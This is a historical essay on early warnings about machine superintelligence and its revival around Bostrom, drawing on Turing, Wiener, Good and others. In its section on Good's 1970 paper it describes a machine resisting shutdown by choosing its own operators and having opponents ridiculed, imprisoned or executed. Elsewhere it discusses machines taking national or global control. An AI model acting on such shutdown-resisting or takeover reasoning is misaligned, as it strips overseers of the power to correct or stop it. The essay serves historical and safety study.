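# How concern about advanced AI revived in the early twenty-first century: the computing pioneers, Nick Bostrom and the rival explanations

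## What was revived, and what has to be explained

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people may build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them, which could lead to human extinction. Some founders of computing, including the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, voiced this worry between about 1950 and 1970, but few researchers took it up after them. Around 2000 a small circle of futurists and philosophers returned to the subject, and by 2015 it had research institutes, wealthy donors and the support of some leading AI scientists. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, became the best-known member of that circle. Participants and critics still disagree about what caused this revival of sustained concern, which began around 2000 and drew public attention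 in 2014 and 2015.

### The vocabulary

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue, and it would not have to be conscious. He excluded organisations such as companies because, although they can do things that no single person can, they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

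Good had used an older phrase, "ultraintelligent machine", for a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this chain an intelligence explosion and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. His inference also assumes that the difficulty of each improvement does not grow faster than the designers' ability.

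The singularity is a supposed point beyond which technological change is too fast or too strange to predict. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good's 1965 paper with the idea, but the word is older. John von Neumann, another founder of computing, used it in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later tied the word to superhuman intellect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge's singularity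 could therefore happen without AI, unlike Good's explosion, in which machines design machines.

Existential risk covers more than extinction. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved the term "existential risk" for those that are both global and terminal. He defined such a risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would meet the second half of this definition even if people lived on for a million years.

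Bostrom divided these risks into four classes, and three of them refer to a "posthuman" stage that humanity might reach. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches that stage. In a "shriek", it reaches only a narrow and poor version of it, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever was worth having. Only the "bang", a sudden extinction, makes sense without the idea of a posthuman stage. That idea comes from transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing. Transhumanist themes are very old, but according to Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), a community of transhumanists formed only in the late 1980s and 1990s, with the help of the internet. Its members hoped new technologies would bring great benefits, and Beard and Torres suggest that paying close attention to those benefits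 gradually made them aware of the harms.

### Three claims that histories run together

Behind the word "concern" stand three separate claims:

- Machines could surpass human beings in intelligence.
- Such machines could escape human control.
- People should work on this danger now, before the machines exist.

A person can accept any of these and doubt the next. Bostrom's 1998 paper dealt only with timing. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected machines to overtake people, and he put the singularity in 2045, but he was far more confident than Vinge that people could keep control (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023).

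Vinge feared the loss of control and named human extinction as one possible result, but he did not ask anyone to prevent it. He argued that competition between nations and firms would keep the work going even if every government were terrified of it, and that confining a superhuman machine was inherently impractical. He thought people could still shape the starting conditions, but admitted that the right way to do so might be hard to identify.

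Good does not fit a simple line of descent from the computing pioneers to later concern about AI. He mentioned control in a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by tying human survival to the early construction of such a machine. Good thought it was urgent to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first felt a similar urgency to build advanced AI. The institute set out to build a safe form of it, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, and only later switched from creating such systems to studying their dangers. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when this happened.

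The claims that machines could surpass people and that they could escape human control were both in print by 1965. The new development after 2000 was a group of people who treated the danger as a field of work and found others to join them and pay for it. An account of why somebody in 1998 expected superintelligence therefore explains only part of the revival.

### From a mailing list to institutes, 1995 to 2015

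| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" |
| 1965 | Good publishes his paper on the ultraintelligent machine |
| 1983 | Vinge first writes about the singularity in print, in the magazine *Omni* |
| 1993 | Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium sponsored by NASA |
| 1998 | Bostrom publishes "How Long Before Superintelligence?" |
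| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute; the computer scientist Bill Joy publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks" |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens at Cambridge |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute begins work |
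| 2015 | AI researchers sign an open letter on robust and beneficial AI; Elon Musk's $10 million gift funds research on the subject |

The 1983 date comes from Vinge's own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Beard and Torres date the founding of Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, but it was founded in 2000, as Burden and colleagues state.

Up to 1998 the table lists only texts, and much of the discussion around the later ones took place on email lists. On 4 August 1998, in *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) posted a definition of superintelligence to the list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. His paper on existential risks started similarly, as a talk to a small interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom asks readers for comments and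 wonders whether the draft might become a white paper. The paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, when he was at Yale. He was surprised, given the stakes, by how little systematic work anyone had done on these risks.

By 2015 the setting was quite different. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists signs of the change: *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, Bill Gates declared himself "in the camp that is concerned", Musk gave his $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a worldwide research programme, and Bostrom won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. It also lists the Cambridge centre, founded by the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, which took the dangers of AI as its main topic. In *Our Final Century* (2003),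 Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, the sudden taking up of the faithful in some Christian accounts of the end of the world. Nine years later he helped set up an institute to study a closely related fear, though he had not necessarily changed his mind about the singularity.

The 2015 open letter shows that concern about advanced AI had become respectable, but not that AI researchers shared it. AI scientists such as Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed the letter and gave the subject a standing that no mailing list could. But the letter praised the great potential of AI and asked for research to make it robust and beneficial, which a researcher could support without believing in an intelligence explosion. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis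 on the theory of strong AI, reports that long-term safety concerns had by then entered the mainstream media and that critical voices remained within the AI community.

### Five explanations

Writers on the subject account for the revival in five main ways.

- An online circle of futurists revived the concern. Beard and Torres give the transhumanists who met through the internet a large part in the story, and the thesis of 2016 names Yudkowsky, after Vinge, as one of the main popularisers of the danger.
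- Philosophical argument revived it, above all Bostrom's. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) finds a noticeable rise in attention to existential risk after Bostrom's work.
- Patrons and institutions made it last. Beard and Torres think that the most significant contribution of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, was perhaps the resources it brought.
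- Progress in AI revived it. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) has discussion of the risks emerging in the 1990s and early 2000s as computing power and the complexity of AI systems grew, after an "AI winter" of reduced funding and disappointed hopes.
- The concern continues an older ideology. On this view, which Beard and Torres apply to the early study of existential risk, it grew from transhumanism and from a form of utilitarianism that seeks the largest possible total of well-being, including the well-being of people who do not yet exist.

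Most of these writers accept more than one of the five explanations. Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's 2014 book and the advances in machine learning since 2012 as jointly a "rallying cry for research talent and funding", which covers argument, progress and money. Beard and Torres combine the online community with the ideology and bring in the money later. Accepting several explanations is consistent, because why Yudkowsky and Bostrom cared in 2000 is a different question from why a donor gave money in 2015.

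The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one cause was sufficient or that another was unnecessary. For instance, if progress in AI had been enough by itself, one would expect alarm to follow the technical advances and to appear first among the people who made them. This can be checked against the dates. It is much harder to test whether Bostrom's arguments persuaded people who would otherwise have stayed indifferent, because most of the evidence is people's later accounts of what moved them.

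### How existing histories divide the period

Burden and colleagues distinguish three eras. Before 2000, they write, thought about human-level AI was extremely speculative. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to reason more formally, using tools from decision theory. They modelled an advanced AI as an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value, and asked what such an agent would do in the real world. The third era began shortly after *Superintelligence* was published, when the field gained funding and more people, and researchers began running experiments in what had been a mostly theoretical field. Between the second and third eras, Burden and colleagues place an "interlude" on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which took off in 2012.

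Beard and Torres's history covers existential risk in general, with AI as one risk among many. Bostrom also saw AI this way in 2002, when he ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Beard and Torres start with a long prehistory of novelists and worried scientists, and then describe three "waves". The first begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper and has a transhumanist outlook. The second belongs to effective altruism, which grew after 2009, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In the third, more recent wave, scholars study how risks arise from whole global systems and draw on a wider range of ethical views. Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not social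 groups, that many scholars moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before.

Both schemes place a beginning between 2000 and 2002, but they differ on the next turning point, which is a book and a technical breakthrough for Burden and colleagues and a movement with money for Beard and Torres. Each choice already leans towards an explanation, so neither scheme is neutral evidence for one. The schemes are also not independent of each other or of the events they describe. SJ Beard co-edited both volumes in which these histories appeared, and Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre, co-edited the one containing the chapter by Burden and colleagues. Both histories begin or end a period with a text by Bostrom, but these connections make that weaker evidence of his importance than the same verdict from two unconnected historians would be.

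## What Turing, von Neumann, Wiener and Good said about machines taking control

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe under his online name. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) listed Turing, von Neumann and Good but left out Wiener, who gave one of the most direct warnings of the four. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had grown over many decades as they passed from person to person. Such a timeline collects passages that resemble later ideas, but some of their authors may have been joking or writing about something else. It is therefore worth going back to the texts, which date from 1948 to 1970, to check, for each one, whether its author thought that machines could surpass people, that they could escape control, and that people should work on the danger right away.

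### Samuel Butler's machines

Turing and Wiener both referred to the English writer Samuel Butler, who applied the theory of evolution to technology in his essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863). Butler wrote that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, that this power would in time be to machines what intellect had been to human beings, and that people would then be the inferior race. He called for people to wage a war to the death against machines and destroy every one.

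The same essay also describes a much milder future. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reproduces a passage in which Butler expects machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because the machines depend on them. He returned to the subject in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872 whose narrator visits a country where his watch provokes fear and anger. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator looks for the reason in an old text called "The Book of the Machines", which takes up chapters 23 to 25.

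It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. His demand to destroy every machine looks like comic exaggeration, but the reasoning behind it is coherent. If minds arose through gradual modification, there is no obvious reason only animals should have them. Turing and Wiener took this idea from Butler.

### Turing's texts, 1948 to 1951

In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing used Butler's idea without naming him. The first objection to intelligent machinery he listed was that people were unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He added that intellectuals had the most to lose and that everyone who accepted the possibility thought it would be very disagreeable. He called the objection purely emotional and saw no need to refute it. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) finds the same argument in Turing's writings and statements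 every year from 1947 to 1951.

Turing's best-known paper on the subject, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), proposed a test in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a person. He gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope that machines cannot think. Turing thought that people who felt this way needed consolation more than an argument, and suggested they might look for consolation in the transmigration of souls. He ended by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. The paper supports the claim that machines could equal people, but does not discuss how people might lose control of them.

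Control came up in two radio talks in 1951. The BBC broadcast Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. Turing mainly argued that digital computers could reasonably be described as brains, but near the end he considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which worries nobody because their intelligence has hardly increased in all the time we have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

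Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. The text was published only after his death. He asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear was probably mistaken, because people would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He said that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

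This is Turing's plainest statement that machines might escape human control. He says the machines would not die and could learn from one another, which explains why they might become very capable but not why they would want control, or how they would get it from people who could still cut the power. He proposed no safeguard.

### Was Turing joking?

Some scholars think that Turing was making fun of the fear of machines. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Oxford University Press in January 2018, presents him as a satirist of both the pessimists and the optimists of his day. British newspapers at the time warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control", and some found a prototype of Turing's computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The essay interprets his remark about machines sharpening their wits as mockery of this alarm,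 and his mention of Butler's satire as a sign of irony. It also notes that in 1952 Turing expected no computer to pass his test for at least a hundred years. Proudfoot (2015) had made a similar case in *Mocking AI Panic*, calling Turing's attitude "gentle mockery", though with a serious edge. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the predictions of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff".

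Other writers think Turing meant what he said. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) calls the May broadcast a "warning" and names it and Good's 1965 paper among the origins of the idea of superintelligence.

Writers on both sides have cut the text in ways that help their case. Wilks skips from Turing's remark about our species being humbled to his remark that the danger can give us anxiety. He leaves out the pigs and rats and the estimate of a thousand years without marking the cut. The passage sounds much graver without the animals. The Oxford essay joins the reference to *Erewhon* from one talk to the remark about pigs and rats from the other, so that Turing seems to label that remark as satire. It also quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" and drops the rest of the phrase. A recording might have helped to settle the matter, but The Aperiodical reports that none of Turing's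 voice survives.

Gonçalves offers a third reading, in which Turing used irony to make a serious point. In this reading, Turing believed in the machines he described, and his target was intellectuals who defended their own position by insisting that no machine could think. There is good evidence that Turing was sincere about the machines. He argued that they were possible in a technical report, in a philosophy journal and on the radio. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing meant the 1950 paper as propaganda for taking thinking machines seriously, and read parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Denis Williams, who knew him at Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly through society. This is more speculative, since it depends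 on reading a political programme into a few ironic passages.

The dispute matters less for the history of concern about AI than one might expect, because Turing asks for no precautions on any of these readings. Taken literally, he predicted that machines would take control but proposed no response. If he was mocking the alarm, he thought planning unnecessary, and if Gonçalves is right, he was partly looking forward to the result. I don't think "warning" is quite the right word for the 1951 talks on any reading, although Turing does say in them that machines might take over.

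### Von Neumann's threshold and the "singularity"

Von Neumann's remarks of 1948 and 1949 come from his theory of automata, machines that work by fixed rules. He wanted to know whether an automaton could build another as complicated as itself. He thought that below a certain level of complication, an automaton had to be more complicated than anything it built, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Above that level, automata could reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that the process could then become "explosive", because each automaton could produce others more complex and more capable than itself.

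lukeprog thinks that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion here. Both men did describe a chain in which the product exceeds its maker. But von Neumann was writing about complexity, and a complex machine need not be intelligent. By "explosive" he meant the opposite of "degenerative", and in these passages he did not say how fast the process would go or what it would mean for human beings. His result makes Good's later chain easier to believe, since it removes a reason for thinking that no machine could build a better one. It does not express any worry about AI.

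The "singularity" remark is even weaker evidence. The only source is a tribute that Ulam published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died, and it gives no date for the conversation. As Ulam remembered it, technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". This may well express unease, but about technology as a whole. Even Vinge, who had good reason to claim von Neumann as a forerunner, did not think it referred to superhuman intellect. The remark is therefore part of the history of the word "singularity", but it is doubtful that it makes von Neumann part of the history of concern about AI.

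### Wiener and the purpose we put into the machine

Wiener, who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), was writing about machines that already existed. He lectured on automation to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* printed an adapted version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that people who believed this often concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they laughed at Butler's prediction.

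His counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to such things as the number of pieces and their mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games to find the weights that would have best fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that such a program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that the makers of these machines do not have completely effective control over them.

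The programmer lost control only in the sense that he could not foresee the machine's moves, though he could still stop the game. Wiener's argument about speed is more worrying. A person controls a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, which works only if the information arrives in time. A driver who notices a wall too late will hit it even with perfect brakes. Wiener thought that people might in principle understand everything a fast machine does, but only after it had finished its task. By the time they knew they should turn it off, the damage might already be done.

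Wiener gave two practical examples. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The other example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The bottle example is weak, because most owners would notice the unsold bottles. The military example is much stronger, because a missile launch is fast and nobody can undo it.

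Wiener compared such machines to magic in folk tales that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

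Wiener thought machines might escape human control without surpassing human intelligence. He expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, and he pointed out that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. But he did think the problem would grow with the machines' abilities. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He warned that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level.

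Wiener also asked people to think about the danger beforehand, writing in one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to advance in step with what the machines can do, and scientists to use all their imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead. This was far from a research programme, as he proposed no institute or particular line of work.

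### Good's argument, step by step

Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. He gave several versions of his argument before the famous one. He already predicted such an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM in June 1959. He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result, he said, could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

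The version of 1965 grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished the first draft in April 1963, according to the note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The central paragraph is very short, and it helps to spell out the steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
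4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same in its turn.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

James Barrat, writing in Gizmodo, calls this "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps are close to a proof, since step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4, which Good did not write out, needs the extra assumption that a better machine is possible. If the first ultraintelligent machine were already near the limit of what any machine can be, a cleverer designer would find little to improve. Step 5 needs the same assumption at every stage.

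Good knew about this problem. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note to the essay, one possible cause of a ceiling is given as the difficulty of organising a brain with too many neurons, since a business or a country can also be too large. An editor of the book it appeared in added, in square brackets, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

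The step from 5 to 6 is the weak one. Even if every machine can design a better successor, the improvements may keep shrinking. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale of design skill, and each machine puts the same effort into designing the next. The first improvement is 10% in both columns of the table below. The percentage gain then doubles every round in the first column and halves in the second.

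| Design round | Ability when returns rise | Ability when returns fall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 132 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 184.8 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 332.6 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 864.9 | 120.6 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so steps 1 to 5 hold in both columns, but only the first column looks like an explosion. In the second, ability never reaches 122, however many rounds there are. Good's premises are compatible with either outcome, so he had not shown that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

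The length of each round matters too. If every round brings a steady 10% gain and takes ten years, ability doubles only about once in seventy years. But better machines might also work faster. If the first round takes one year and each later round is shorter in proportion to the designer's ability, the rounds last 1 year, 0.91 years, 0.83 years and so on, and an unlimited number of them would fit into 11 years. A steady gain is therefore enough for an explosion if speed rises with ability. Falling returns would still not produce one, because a machine whose ability stays below 122 never works much more than a fifth faster than the first one.

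Good offered some evidence about which case is more realistic. He wrote in 1962 that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that humans had existed for only about the last million. He inferred that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but a small further increase in cost would produce the intelligence of a young Newton or better. He used similar reasoning in 1965 against the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that an ultraintelligent machine could probably be built for about double the cost.

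This is a reason to expect that machines would not stop at the human level, since nothing makes that level a natural limit. It is much weaker evidence about returns far above that level, where neither evolution nor engineering has produced any examples. Yudkowsky later restated Good's idea as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. He called the whole matter an open problem, which seems to me the right description of step 6.

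Good also considered an objection from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. This reply addresses the case of a selfish machine, but Good's argument still assumes that people would not or could not stop the process.

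Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors count against his judgement of how hard AI would be, but they do not refute his argument about what would happen once such a machine existed.

### Good on control, from 1962 to 1998

Good was fairly relaxed about control in his early writing. In his 1962 essay he recommended that there eventually be only one of these machines, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together ("Oracles of the world unite!"), which might lead to world government.

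By 1970 Good was more worried. In a paper on the social effects of computers, which lukeprog quotes, he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the near future deserved attention, because the consequences "would be so enormous, good or bad". He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to consider them.

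In the paper, Good also argued that a machine might keep people from switching it off. Turing had assumed that cutting the power would work, and Wiener had feared that people would do it too late. Good thought the machine could recommend its own operators and advise that they be well paid. It could choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they do with politicians.

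The argument depends on people following the machine's advice and on the machine having some reason to stay switched on, which Good did not supply. But it shows that an off switch is only as reliable as the people in charge of it, and that an adviser cleverer than they are could influence who those people were. This fills part of the gap that Turing left in 1951 by describing how a machine without physical power could come to control people who do have it.

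Good did not simply oppose such machines, however. In the same paper he wrote that a world in which machines had replaced people and were not conscious would have zero value, which he thought made it better than societies in which most people had lived in misery. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical machine. This reversed the order he had recommended in 1959, when he thought the important thing was to give the machines the right aim.

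Good's last reported view was much darker. Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good revised the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, about the survival of man, in an autobiographical statement written in the third person. Good now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The evidence is Barrat's quotation from this unpublished statement, and Good died in 2009, before the book appeared. The report is still believable, because Good had named extermination as a possible outcome as early as 1959. If Barrat's account is accurate, Good had come to think that outcome more likely.

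### Who warned, who speculated and who joked

| Text | Machines could surpass people | They could escape control | People should work on it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lectures, 1948 and 1949 | No claim about intelligence | No | No |
| Turing's paper, 1950 | Could compete with them | No | No |
| Turing's radio talks, 1951 | Yes | Yes, on an assumption | No |
| Good's IBM lecture, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Only the advice about aims |
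| Wiener's article, 1960 | At some tasks | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Good's paper, 1965 | Yes | In a proviso | No, people should build the machine soon |
| Good's paper, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an association |

Wiener warned about machines taking control, and so did Good in 1970. Von Neumann's speculations were about other matters. Turing speculated and joked about machines taking control, but his jokes do not show that he disbelieved what he said. Good also joked while making serious claims. He put a pun on the *Communist Manifesto* into an essay whose main prediction he took seriously enough to give it a date, and he invented the "Ludditeniks" in the middle of his most earnest argument about control.

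Later writers, including Vinge and Bostrom, have mostly quoted a paragraph from Good's 1965 paper, in which he wanted an ultraintelligent machine built quickly. His 1970 paper is more relevant to a history of warnings because in it he asked for organised work on safeguards, but far fewer people cite it.

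## Why few took up the warning between 1965 and 1993

### Bostrom's charge against the founders of AI

Ten scientists met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 for a workshop widely regarded as the beginning of AI as a field. Among the things their funding proposal said they hoped to make machines do was "improve themselves". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) was astonished that the founders of AI had worried so little about where this might lead. He wrote that they expected machines to reach human intelligence soon but mostly did not consider that machines might surpass it, and that they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety. He suggested that imagining a machine as clever as a person had exhausted their powers of speculation.

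The warnings of Wiener and Good do not answer this charge, because neither man was at Dartmouth. Bostrom quotes Good just before making the charge. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* names Turing, Wiener and Good among those who pointed to the risks, but also Marvin Minsky, one of the ten at Dartmouth. At least two others from Dartmouth also discussed machines that might surpass people or escape their control.

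- Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a learning checkers program like the one in Wiener's article. Wiener's warnings made headlines, and Samuel was among those who pushed back, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. In a reply to Wiener in *Science* in 1960, Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's.
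- Minsky told Pamela McCorduck, for her 1979 history of AI, that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe.
- Ray Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that within about ten years of the first human-level AI, people could build ten thousand copies of it, with a combined ability close to that of all computer scientists.

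Minsky went further in 1984, in an afterword to Vinge's novella "True Names". He wrote that people who let a servant choose the means risk finding out too late that it has misunderstood their goals. He used "The Monkey's Paw" as an example, as Wiener had. He also doubted that people have clear goals to hand over. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that make themselves more powerful, because a slight accident of careless design might lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. The afterword combines Wiener's worry about purposes with Good's idea of self-improvement, and is closer to the arguments of the 2000s than anything else from the period.

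Bostrom's charge is therefore roughly right about the 1950s and 1960s but too strong about later years. Even in the early period, Samuel had considered the danger and rejected it rather than overlooking it.

### Warnings from outside the Dartmouth group

Luke Muehlhauser's timeline presents a more gradual history. Writing as lukeprog, he said he hoped it would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". Like Bostrom, he thought that the early AI scientists had shown little interest in safety. Most of the writers he quoted worked outside AI.

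One of them was the British writer Maxwell Cade, who in 1966 described a dilemma for governments. A nation that built a superhuman machine would want its advice on policy. If the nation restricted the machine's data, the advice would be poor, but if it didn't, it would in effect hand control of the country to the machine. Cade expected some nation to hand over control because of the power this would bring. Other nations would then have to do the same or submit, and the process would end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

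In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence about the survival of man almost word for word. He added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant, and doubted that a merely intelligent man could predict its effects. He offered little argument for this, but the borrowing shows that people were still reading Good.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that people should build them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture could cope with larger disasters. Since very large disasters are rarer, he thought a culture that grew quickly enough might have some chance of surviving forever.

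The mathematics behind this is sound. Suppose a civilisation starts with a 10% risk of destruction per century. If the risk never changes, its chance of lasting 5,000 years is about 1 in 200. If growth halves the risk every century, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. But Moravec was counting the survival of the culture, which he was content for machines to inherit, and someone who wants human beings to survive would count replacement by machines as one of the disasters.

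It is less clear that the ideas passed from one person to another. Lukasiewicz plainly took his from Good, and Minsky discussed earlier fiction. But Cade's book appeared in the same year as *Colossus*, a novel by D. F. Jones in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build such machines and one of the machines seizes control of the planet. Cade and Jones seem more likely to have had the same idea independently. If so, the idea was fairly easy to have, but it lacked people who would work on it.

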